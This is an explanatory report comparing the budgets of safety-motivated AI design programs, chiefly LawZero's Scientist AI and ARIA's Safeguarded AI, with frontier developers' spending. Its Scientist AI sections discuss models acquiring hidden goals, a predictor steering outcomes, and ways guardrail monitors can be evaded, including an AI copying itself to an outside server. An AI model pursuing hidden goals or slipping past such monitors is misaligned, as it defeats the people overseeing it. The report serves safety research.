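# Funding of safety-motivated AI architecture programs compared with frontier AI budgets

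## What is being compared, and in what units

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other frontier AI companies build their systems in broadly the same way. They train a very large model on text and other data, then train it further to carry out tasks for users. A few organisations want to design AI differently, mainly because their founders expect the result to be safer. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Conjecture, a London company, proposed cognitive emulation, in which an AI would reason in steps that people can follow and check. All of them have far less money than the frontier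 developers, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts.

Comparisons usually set tens of millions of dollars against tens of billions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* compared LawZero's initial $30 million and team of over a dozen researchers with an AI industry of roughly $1 trillion. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and budgets.

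That picture is now partly out of date. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). If the full sum arrives, funding for the best-known safety program will rise from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Meanwhile, frontier developers' contracts have grown to hundreds of billions. Neither figure is a yearly budget, so comparing them is of little help in judging what either side can do in a given year.

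### How a frontier model is made

Pretraining comes first. It starts with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. This process repeats over trillions of fragments. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

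In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Chips are less busy than in pretraining because the model has to write out each attempt before the procedure can grade it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 per cent. An hour of rented hardware therefore buys fewer operations in reinforcement learning.

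Most research computing goes to work that customers never see. Before the training run that produces a named model, a company runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. Some of this work is unavoidable because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI notes that testing whether an algorithm scales often takes a lot of computing. A company behind the frontier should be able to use less computing for research by copying what already works. Denain and Wu looked for this reduction at two Chinese developers and found a hint of it at MiniMax but no clear sign at Z.ai. A program with a new design has less to copy, since nobody has yet established which of its ideas work at scale.

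Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer customers, and its cost rises with use. A company may do all four kinds of work on the same machines, as Anthropic does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between them. Any outside account of its research costs is therefore partly estimation.

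### Five sums on the developers' side

The cost of a final training run is the smallest of the figures in circulation. It covers the single computation that produced the released model, pretraining and reinforcement learning together, and leaves out the trial runs before it. Denain and Wu calculate it as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

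A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would need about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. This assumes chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, run at a quarter of that peak, and cost $2 an hour. At a tenth of peak, the run would cost $56 million.

Where Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the number of computing operations, as with GPT-4.5, it estimated cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the training time (90 to 165 days), and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The low figures together give $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the second digit of a published training cost is not very meaningful. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) notes that rental prices overstate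 the cost for developers that own their chips or rent them on private terms, so it also calculates cost by spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its working life.

Yearly research compute is a larger sum that covers all the computing a company uses in a year for experiments, training and internal research. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of that spending. Their share of the operations actually performed is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

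Total research spending includes staff as well as hardware and energy. For the models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* examined in depth, research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost when their shares in the company were included, and 19 to 33 per cent when they were not. With shares included, development cost between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the hardware and energy alone. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the proportion may have changed since. Anthropic's accounts also count the company's own everyday use of its model, Claude, as research spending, which further complicates the comparison.

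Capital expenditure, the money spent on lasting assets (here mostly data centres and chips), is a poor guide to what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure near $1 trillion a year, but concludes that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. The company that pays for a data centre is also often not the one that uses it. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and bought its computing from cloud companies, while SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts the computing each developer uses separately from what it owns.

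Anthropic had $900.9 billion in multi-year purchase commitments, including leases, in November 2026, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest stretches to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Spreading the total evenly over nineteen years gives $47 billion a year, which understates the first year's payments because more of the money is due early. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that about half of a slightly earlier total falls due before the end of 2030.

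The contracts also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic must pay Google a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, but its agreement with SpaceXAI is for "up to" $120.5 billion, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the total excludes arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic estimates at a further $150 billion to $175 billion.

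Adding these sums together would count the same chips several times. Epoch AI describes how investors lend the money for hardware upfront against a laboratory's promise of payments over many years. The hardware is a capital cost for whoever buys it and a commitment for the laboratory. Once it is running, its cost also appears each year in the laboratory's spending on research or serving.

### Four sums on the safety programs' side

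The safety programs' figures are smaller and just as hard to interpret. Money raised is a running total of gifts since an organisation began, and it does not show how much is left. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, but LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant it had just received.

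A funder that commits "up to" a certain amount may end up paying less, but news coverage tends to drop the qualifier. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the Canadian and German money as "secured". Currencies can also be misreported. The German translation of LawZero's announcement uses US dollars in its headline and Canadian dollars in its text, so a reader who trusts the headline overstates the sum by about a third.

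The amount paid out matters most for judging what a program has been able to do, but it is the figure funders publish least often. A government agency may announce a budget, award part of it, and pay the winners in stages as they deliver, so accurate figures for a program's budget, awards and payments can differ widely in the same month.

Donated computing is time on someone else's machines. It can be worth a good deal to a small laboratory, but it belongs on a separate line from cash because it can't pay salaries and its dollar value depends on the price the donor chooses. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, a million donated chip-hours are worth $1.5 million to $3 million.

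### Rules for the comparison

Yearly rates are the preferred unit wherever the funding term is known. Bengio told Axios (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025) that LawZero's first $30 million should fund its basic research for about 18 months, or about $20 million a year. Where a funder has given no term, the yearly figure has to be a range, stated with the shortest and longest terms assumed. For example, $100 million over three to five years is $20 million to $33 million a year. For developers' contracts, the amount due in a named year is a better measure than any average. An "up to" sum should be treated as a maximum until there is evidence of payment.

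Amounts are in US dollars unless marked otherwise, at these rates:

- The pound is $1.33, the rate implied on 26 October 2026 by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, which printed its figures in both currencies.
- The Chinese yuan is 7.2 to the dollar, the 2025 average that Denain and Wu use.
- The Canadian dollar is $0.75, a rougher rate as of LawZero's launch in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article, gives the launch funding as $40 million, apparently in Canadian dollars, where other accounts have US$30 million.
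- The euro is C$1.60, and so about US$1.20, from TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish report of September 2026 that valued €100 million at a little over C$160 million.

At US$0.75 to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about $225 million. The rate could be off by a few cents, which would shift the result by perhaps $10 million, but this hardly matters when the budgets differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

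The choice of quantity affects the comparison far more than the exchange rate does. For example, suppose a non-profit has been promised up to $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year. A company spends $1 billion on the final training run of its new model and has the other costs in the table.

| What one counts for the invented company | Amount | Multiple of the non-profit's $20 million a year |
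|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1 billion | 50 |
| Research compute, one year | $10 billion | 500 |
| Total research spending, one year | $15 billion | 750 |
| Suppliers' capital expenditure on its behalf, one year | $40 billion | 2,000 |
| Purchase commitments over ten years | $100 billion | 5,000 |

The most defensible comparison is that the company spends 750 times as much on research as the non-profit, because the company's $15 billion and the non-profit's $20 million both cover salaries and computing. Other true figures can give a multiple of 50, which makes the non-profit look like a contender, or 5,000, which makes it look hopeless. Comparing the non-profit's whole $100 million ceiling with the training run lowers the multiple to 10. The multiple of 500 is also suspect, because it compares the company's research computing with the non-profit's entire yearly budget. If the non-profit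 spends only $5 million of that budget on computing, the like-for-like multiple for research computing is 2,000.

### Which programs count

This comparison includes programs that aim to build a system of distinct design, chose that design mainly for safety, and have a published funding figure. The third condition is merely practical, and the first two exclude more programs.

Anthropic counts as a frontier developer here because it trains general-purpose models by the standard route, although its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and many of its staff would say that safety is why they work there. Teams that test or monitor existing models are also excluded from the safety-motivated architecture programs, however valuable their work, because they aren't developing an alternative design.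 Companies that pursue unusual designs in the hope of cheaper or more capable AI are excluded because safety isn't their motive, but they are still useful as evidence of what an alternative design costs.

Distinctness is a matter of degree, because a program can be new in the respect that matters for safety and still get part of its foundation free. Bengio told Axios that Scientist AI's training principle is "completely different" but that it can use recent advances in machine learning. LawZero also planned to start from openly available models, whose developers have already paid to train them.

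The relevant developer costs also depend on what a program intends to build. Bengio presented the launch money as enough to demonstrate a method, and hoped that donors, governments or AI companies would then pay to train the system at frontier scale. He thought this larger expense was unavoidable. One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail model, which assesses whether another AI's intended action is too risky and can block it, and Bengio thought a guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

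## Scientist AI: from $30 million in donations to a C$300 million public commitment

Scientist AI is a proposed system that predicts what agents will do without being an agent itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the case for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, arguing that pretraining and reinforcement learning can together give a model goals that its designers never specified. Pretraining teaches a model to continue human text, much of which comes from people who want something, conceal something or hope to persuade. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on whoever scores them. The paper, dated July 2026, offers definitions, arguments and proofs but leaves empirical validation to future work, so there is no trained model with a size or scores to report.

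### From raw text to a guarded answer

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to relabel the training data. Software turns each source into statements that are either true or false, and labels each one a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a given place and time. A page by the Flat Earth Society enters the data as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", followed by the claim, so the record is true even though the claim is false. Training then rewards the system for explaining why the society wrote what it did, but not for writing like the society.

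Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it. A developer would have to relabel as much text as language models are trained on, and errors in sorting would put some false claims among the facts.

The second component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns the probability that y is true given x. Its target is what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior:

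P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n relabelled records, and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers a vast range of causal models (programs that describe how some facts bring about others) and favours shorter ones. The records shift weight towards the models that explain them best, which gives the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the network approximates it, using a training loss that reaches zero only when every answer matches it.

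Most of what people write about the world would enter the data only as claims, so the Predictor needs a way to learn whether they are true. A third component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. For a record of the form "A claimed X", these must include "X is true". The Predictor gives that statement a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the whole explanation fits the data. The probability rises if the truth of X would help explain several measurements and the writings of unconnected authors. A user can then ask about X itself instead of what a person would say about X.

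This depends on the network interpreting "X is true" as intended in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues list that as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as asking the same question in both forms, or paraphrasing and translating it.

The Explainer can also improve answers when the system is in use. Suppose someone asks whether a compound is toxic, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the compound binds to a certain receptor. The Predictor estimates a 0.7 chance of binding, a 0.6 chance of toxicity if the compound binds, and a 0.1 chance of toxicity if it doesn't. The combined answer is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the user can inspect the reasoning. Harder questions need more statements and more passes through the network, so careful answers will cost more to produce than quick ones.

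The design also forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting versions of the Predictor based on what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, when people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and subtler feedback, such as keeping whichever saved version made the fewest errors in use. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but may not feed them back into the current one.

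The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If publishing a price forecast would move the market, the Predictor estimates the price that would follow publication, and the surrounding software searches for a forecast that remains correct once published.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the ban with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The system's prediction influences the next step, and any prediction between 25 and 75 per cent makes itself true. A system with a hidden goal could use this freedom to steer. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of a step to the right, minus one half, when the marker is at position z. Left and right are interchangeable in this setting, so a Predictor that is indifferent to consequences must satisfy

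b(−z) = −b(z)

It therefore can't steer the marker towards +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection is only as strong as the symmetries in the situation, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many real situations have enough of them. They also require only the training process to be indifferent, since a half-trained network may break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

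The last step is the guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once on the assumption that the software releases an answer and once on the assumption that it withholds it:

rise = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The software withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that lifts the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a rise of 2.3, but release one that lifts the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a rise of 0.7. Developers could run a similar test on actions that a separate AI agent proposes, a use that SiliconANGLE (2025) described when LawZero launched.

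Small increases in risk can accumulate. If ten answers in a row each add 0.7 to the log-odds of harm, the chance of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, even though every answer passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their argument must also assume that the total increase across a sequence of guarded answers stays acceptable. Whoever deploys the system would have to establish that separately.

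### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem addresses the fear that training might happen to produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. At every step of training, it holds that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any group.

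Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns per user, or 10,000 in total. If one network in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the dangerous share of networks is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. However, errors in a neural network tend to have common causes, and one mistake about what harms people could produce all 10,000.

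The theorem only requires C to be finite. If R is one in a trillion and C is a trillion, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. We might expect C to be small because the ban on learning from consequences leaves training with no direct signal about which networks are dangerous. This is plausible, but nobody can currently calculate C or R for a real network. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find them would prove little.

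The theorem does not cover misuse, hostile inputs, the safety of agents built around the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. The last exclusion bears directly on the budget, because a Predictor trained on a small budget is the most likely to make such mistakes, and a guardrail that misses a danger through an honest mistake still lets it through.

### The money so far

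LawZero opened in June 2025 with about $30 million and 15 staff. Bengio estimated that the money would last 18 months. That is about $1.3 million a year per employee, so the budget presumably covered hiring and computing as well as existing salaries. At the same rate, the roughly $5 million LawZero had added by August 2025 would last another three months, so it needed new money by about early 2027 even if it didn't grow.

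The July 2026 paper has sixteen authors, ten of whom give LawZero as an affiliation. The others are at Arb Research, Berkeley and Oxford, among other places. The paper's acknowledgements also include public bodies, among them Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, so these researchers had received some public support before the large commitment.

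LawZero (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Nvidia, Jaan Tallinn and the Gates Foundation among its philanthropic backers. The list gives no amounts and does not separate cash from donated computing.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. The formal argument came out six months later and was not yet supported by experiments. Meanwhile, LawZero was seeking public money. The Logic reported that when Ottawa first promised support, LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from the federal government or in total.

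Canada and Germany together committed up to C$300 million, announced at a conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026. TVN24 gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million, which it values at over C$160 million. Those shares add up to more than C$310 million, so the C$300 million may be a rounded figure or a joint ceiling slightly below the two pledges. The discrepancy is about 3 per cent, too small to affect any comparison with the frontier developers.

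More importantly, LawZero's announcement gives no period for the funding, no conditions that LawZero must meet and no record of any payment.

The C$300 million ceiling, about US$225 million, is seven and a half times the $30 million in launch donations. Yearly spending would grow by a smaller factor, because the full amount spread over three to five years comes to $45 million to $75 million a year, roughly two to four times the original $20 million a year.

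The public commitment would also make governments the source of about 85 per cent of LawZero's funding with a published amount. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Ministers from both countries presented the funding partly as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, and the plans include a Berlin office and computing in Canada. None of this shows that either government will influence the research, but LawZero will depend on their continued funding.

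The money is for computing and a larger research team. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, are to provide dedicated infrastructure in Canada, but the announcement does not specify the number of chips, the delivery schedule, the price, or whether LawZero will own or rent the machines.

If LawZero spent half of the US$225 million on chips at $2 an hour, it could buy roughly 56 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,600 chips continuously for four years. That would support a serious research programme, including many medium-sized experiments, but not frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 training run alone used at least 40,000 chips.

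### What the first stage can demonstrate

At the launch, Bengio planned to prove the method cheaply on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and then ask donors, governments or AI companies for the rest of the funding. LawZero still describes its research as a "multi-step pathway". Canada and Germany have now promised far more than the first stage was expected to cost. Their commitments came two months after a paper that contained no results from that stage.

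The first stage would also be less informative than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues write in the paper that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, because their guarantees rely on training with relabelled data, though they allow that converting such a model could provide evidence that their approach is safer and reasons more accurately. A good result would therefore suggest that the new training objective helps, but it wouldn't show whether a Predictor trained from scratch can match ordinary models. A bad result would be hard to interpret, since it might be caused by habits of imitation left over from the original model. Training small Predictors from scratch at several sizes would be a better test, and LawZero can probably afford it.

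Such a test would also help measure the efficiency multiplier, the capability a method yields per unit of computing relative to the standard method. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Predictor would keep the abilities of an ordinary language model while using the same architecture, data and computing. They argue that one can recover next-word prediction by querying the Predictor for the probability that a text's continuation begins with a given word. If they are right, the multiplier could be close to 1. They call this an engineering requirement and have not verified it. Relabelling the data, training the Explainer and averaging over explanations all require extra computing, so a multiplier below 1 is the safer guess until someone measures it.

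Getting AI companies to pay may also have become harder. They would need to train a model from scratch using a method that has no published results at scale, and Yoshua Bengio's website now promotes an op-ed titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

### Must a guardrail match the agent it watches?

Bengio thinks a modest model can't guard a powerful one. If it could, LawZero could avoid most of the cost of frontier-scale training. The guardrail's formula, which compares the chance of harm with and without a proposed action, helps explain his view. Suppose an agent proposes a software update that opens a way into a hospital's network, and the Predictor isn't capable enough at software to detect this. Its two estimates will be almost the same, so the guardrail will let the update through.

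On the other hand, checking is often much easier than doing. A simple program can verify a proof that took a mathematician years to find. A guardrail also has a narrower job than the agent, since it only has to estimate whether an action makes harm more likely. It can spend longer on each action than the agent does, and the surrounding software can prompt the agent for an explanation or limit it to smaller steps. Most importantly, a weak guardrail could block every action it couldn't assess, as long as it could detect when its estimates were unreliable. LawZero could build one from an open-weight model without paying for frontier training.

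This probably won't work for the most capable agents. Unlike a proof, which contains everything needed to check it, a proposed action can't be checked without forecasting its effects on the world a month later, and better forecasting is much of what a more capable model provides. A fixed guardrail will also block more of the agents' useful work as they improve, which gives their owners more reason to loosen the threshold.

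A small Predictor may also make confident errors. Bengio and colleagues show that such errors become rare as training compute grows, assuming the network converges on its target. This result applies only to the mix of questions that the system normally receives. An agent searching for inputs that the guardrail misjudges would produce a different mix, and the paper does not cover hostile inputs.

Bengio's premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but reasonable for the agents that worry him most. The guardrail needs to match the agent at predicting harm in the field where the agent works. A much smaller model might be enough to guard an agent that only books hospital appointments, but if an agent has broad access to computers, money and people, it is hard to name a subject in which the guardrail could safely be weaker than the agent. An experiment could settle much of this by pairing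 guardrails of several sizes with a stronger agent and counting the harmful actions each guardrail misses at the same rate of false alarms.

If a guardrail must be as capable as the agent it monitors, the cheapest solution is to use an existing frontier model, since a developer has already paid to train it. But according to the diagnosis behind Scientist AI, that model may have picked up unintended goals in the same way as the agent. LawZero would then need a frontier-level model trained from scratch on relabelled data, and would have to replace it regularly because a guardrail that matches this year's agents may be too weak for next year's.

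## Safeguarded AI: a £59 million programme that cancelled its model-building award

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million (about $78 million) to Safeguarded AI, with Bengio as scientific director. The programme began by assuming that the most capable AI systems might not be trustworthy, but that people could still use them if their work came with a proof that a simple program could check. LawZero, by contrast, hopes to train an AI that people can trust. ARIA set aside £18 million of the programme's money for the machine learning, then cancelled that award before anyone received it.

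### Proof in place of testing

In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the thesis he wrote as the programme's first director, David Dalrymple argued that safety tests cover too few cases to support a guarantee. An evaluator asks a model a finite list of questions and counts the unsafe answers. One unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but a clean result reveals little about questions the evaluator didn't ask. Red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same limitation. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in a possibly infinite set, the chance that the system causes harm is at most p per cent.

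Such a statement first requires a formal model of the part of the world the AI will act on, such as an electricity grid. This world model lists the states the grid can be in and the rules by which one state follows another. AI assistants would draft it from scientific papers and measurements, and human experts would review each change. Some uncertainties in the model have known odds, but where nobody can give odds, the guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

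A specification then states, in the same language, what counts as safe. One of Dalrymple's examples amounts to

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The second condition keeps the AI from failing the test because of accidents that would have happened anyway. But an AI that stands by during a preventable blackout also passes, so the designers need a separate specification of what the AI should achieve.

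Next, a highly capable AI in a secure environment searches for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) and a certificate that the policy meets the specification. A small program, which people have formally verified, checks the certificate. The policy is used only if the certificate passes. Dalrymple calls this safeguard a gatekeeper.

Finding a certificate can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Suppose a controller manages the water level in a deep reservoir. According to the world model, the level rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls by 1 cm. The reservoir overflows if the water ever gets 7 cm above its starting level. If h is the height above that level in centimetres, the AI could offer the function

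V(h) = 4^(h − 7)

The checker confirms that V is never negative, that it reaches 1 at overflow, and that its expected value does not grow from one minute to the next. The last is true because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1. A standard theorem then limits the chance of ever overflowing to V(0), which is 4⁻⁷, or about 0.006 per cent, within the limit of 10⁻⁴ (0.01 per cent). The check doesn't depend on how the AI found V. Functions like this are called supermartingales, and they are among the certificates that Dalrymple lists.

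The guarantee depends on the 0.2 being accurate. If heavy rain makes the level rise with probability 0.4, the true chance of an overflow is about 6 per cent, nearly a thousand times the certified figure, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple therefore proposed starting with systems that scientists already understand well and can predict. He also wanted monitors to compare incoming measurements with the model while the system runs. If a safety check failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but worse performance would take over.

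Dalrymple hoped that demonstrations in a few industries would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simple game-theoretic model, rivals could rationally agree to this if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In a revised thesis, he put the prevailing belief at 30 years and 3 per cent, and aimed to move it to 13 years and 6 per cent. These numbers are assumptions, but they explain how a £59 million programme might matter beside much larger budgets. It had to convince others that the approach was feasible, which would give them a reason to pay for the remaining work.

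### How ARIA divided the money

The programme started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA originally split it into tooling (the languages, software and proof checker), machine learning, and applications, and offered funding for them through separate calls.

Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice from a public network that publicises research funding, advertised up to £3.5 million for theory in the first year. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed £14.2 million over 27 to 30 months for the software backend and user interfaces. Another Innovate UK Business Connect notice advertised £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on the programme's social and political side. ARIA (2024) budgeted £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and £8.4 million for a second. The machine learning money was split into £1 million for planning and £18 million for the work itself.

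| Part of the programme | Purpose | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs | up to £3.5 million |
| Backend and interfaces | Databases, proof-checking software and tools for human experts | £14.2 million |
| Sociotechnical work, first phase | Ways for affected groups to set acceptable risks | £3.4 million |
| Machine learning, planning | Detailed proposals from up to five teams | £1 million |
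| Machine learning, main award | AI that builds world models, verifies plans and trains policies | £18 million |
| Applications, first phase | Requirements and early models in particular industries | £5.4 million |
| Applications, second phase | Products or pilots in two to four industries | £8.4 million |

These sums total £53.9 million. The remaining £5.1 million presumably includes funding for theory after the first year. The main machine learning award was the largest grant, at about 30 per cent of the programme's £59 million.

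Most of the other grants were small. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards, but its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects, mostly at universities. If ARIA kept to its funding ceiling, the average project received no more than about £160,000 in its first year. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported nine applications teams, including one studying how AI agents could coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Grants of this size can support specialist research groups but can't pay for training large models.

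### What the £18 million was meant to buy

An early notice, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, described the £18 million as money to "kickstart" the machine learning work. ARIA expected the recipient to raise more elsewhere. A diagram in Dalrymple's thesis sizes each part of the tooling and machine learning roughly by its estimated cost, but it gives no amounts, so readers can't use it to work out the cost of a complete gatekeeper.

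ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for planning proposals, describes four connected objectives that the recipient would have had. The first two were to develop AI that turns human knowledge into formal world models, and AI that reasons from those models without contradicting itself. Exact reasoning is often too slow, so neural networks would approximate the answers or guide exact algorithms. The third was to verify that a plan is safe, either by finding a certificate or by estimating the chance of harm and rejecting plans above a threshold. The fourth was to train policies that perform well and stay safe over a limited period, with a backup policy for when verification fails.

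The third objective was looser than the original design. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple also accepted estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only as computing power grows without limit, provided that training includes a search for worst cases. This widened the choice of methods and brought the programme closer to Scientist AI, whose Predictor also approximates probabilities with a neural network. But a real computer never reaches that limit, so these estimates don't give the firm bound of the reservoir example.

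None of the four objectives required a new base model. The recipient would fine-tune copies of an existing frontier model for different jobs. This would avoid the cost of pretraining, but the recipient would need either an open-weight model or a developer willing to give it enough access.

ARIA first offered planning grants to teams of one or two full-time staff, who had three and a half months to write a full proposal and could discuss it with Dalrymple and Bengio. Conjecture received one of these grants. ARIA's June 2025 *Safeguarded AI* call then invited applications for the main award, including from teams without a planning grant. The award would fund one organisation from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

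That organisation had to be a non-profit based in Britain. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, a fifth of ARIA's contribution. The successful team would have had at least £21.6 million, or £10.8 million a year.

ARIA worried that AI able to satisfy any specification could satisfy a harmful one, so it demanded strict controls. The non-profit's board would have the sole mission of ensuring that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. Staff would work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model parameters and specific algorithmic ideas. Applicants had to explain how they would preserve the non-profit structure and stop the technology from passing to a successor company.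 The application allowed up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones.

These conditions must have narrowed the field. Applications were open from 25 June to 1 October, so a new team had just over three months to design an institution, plan its security, find £3.6 million in pledges and recruit researchers whom frontier developers also wanted to hire. Teams with planning grants had only a few weeks' head start.

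### A cancellation close to the deadline

ARIA never chose a recipient. Dalrymple described the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He had told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could withdraw so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

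Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time. The last four or five models had also exceeded expectations in measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete. He now expected many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

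ARIA had warned applicants in April that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence, so weak proposals could also explain an empty shortlist. Dalrymple instead attributes the likely result to the falling value of the work, and ARIA was not due to review the full proposals until late October. However, he knew something about the applicants from the planning stage, and a funder has little reason to criticise applicants in public, so the quality of the teams may have made the decision easier.

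### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Ammann later took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tooling, to widen its scope and speed up delivery. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient to powerful AI.

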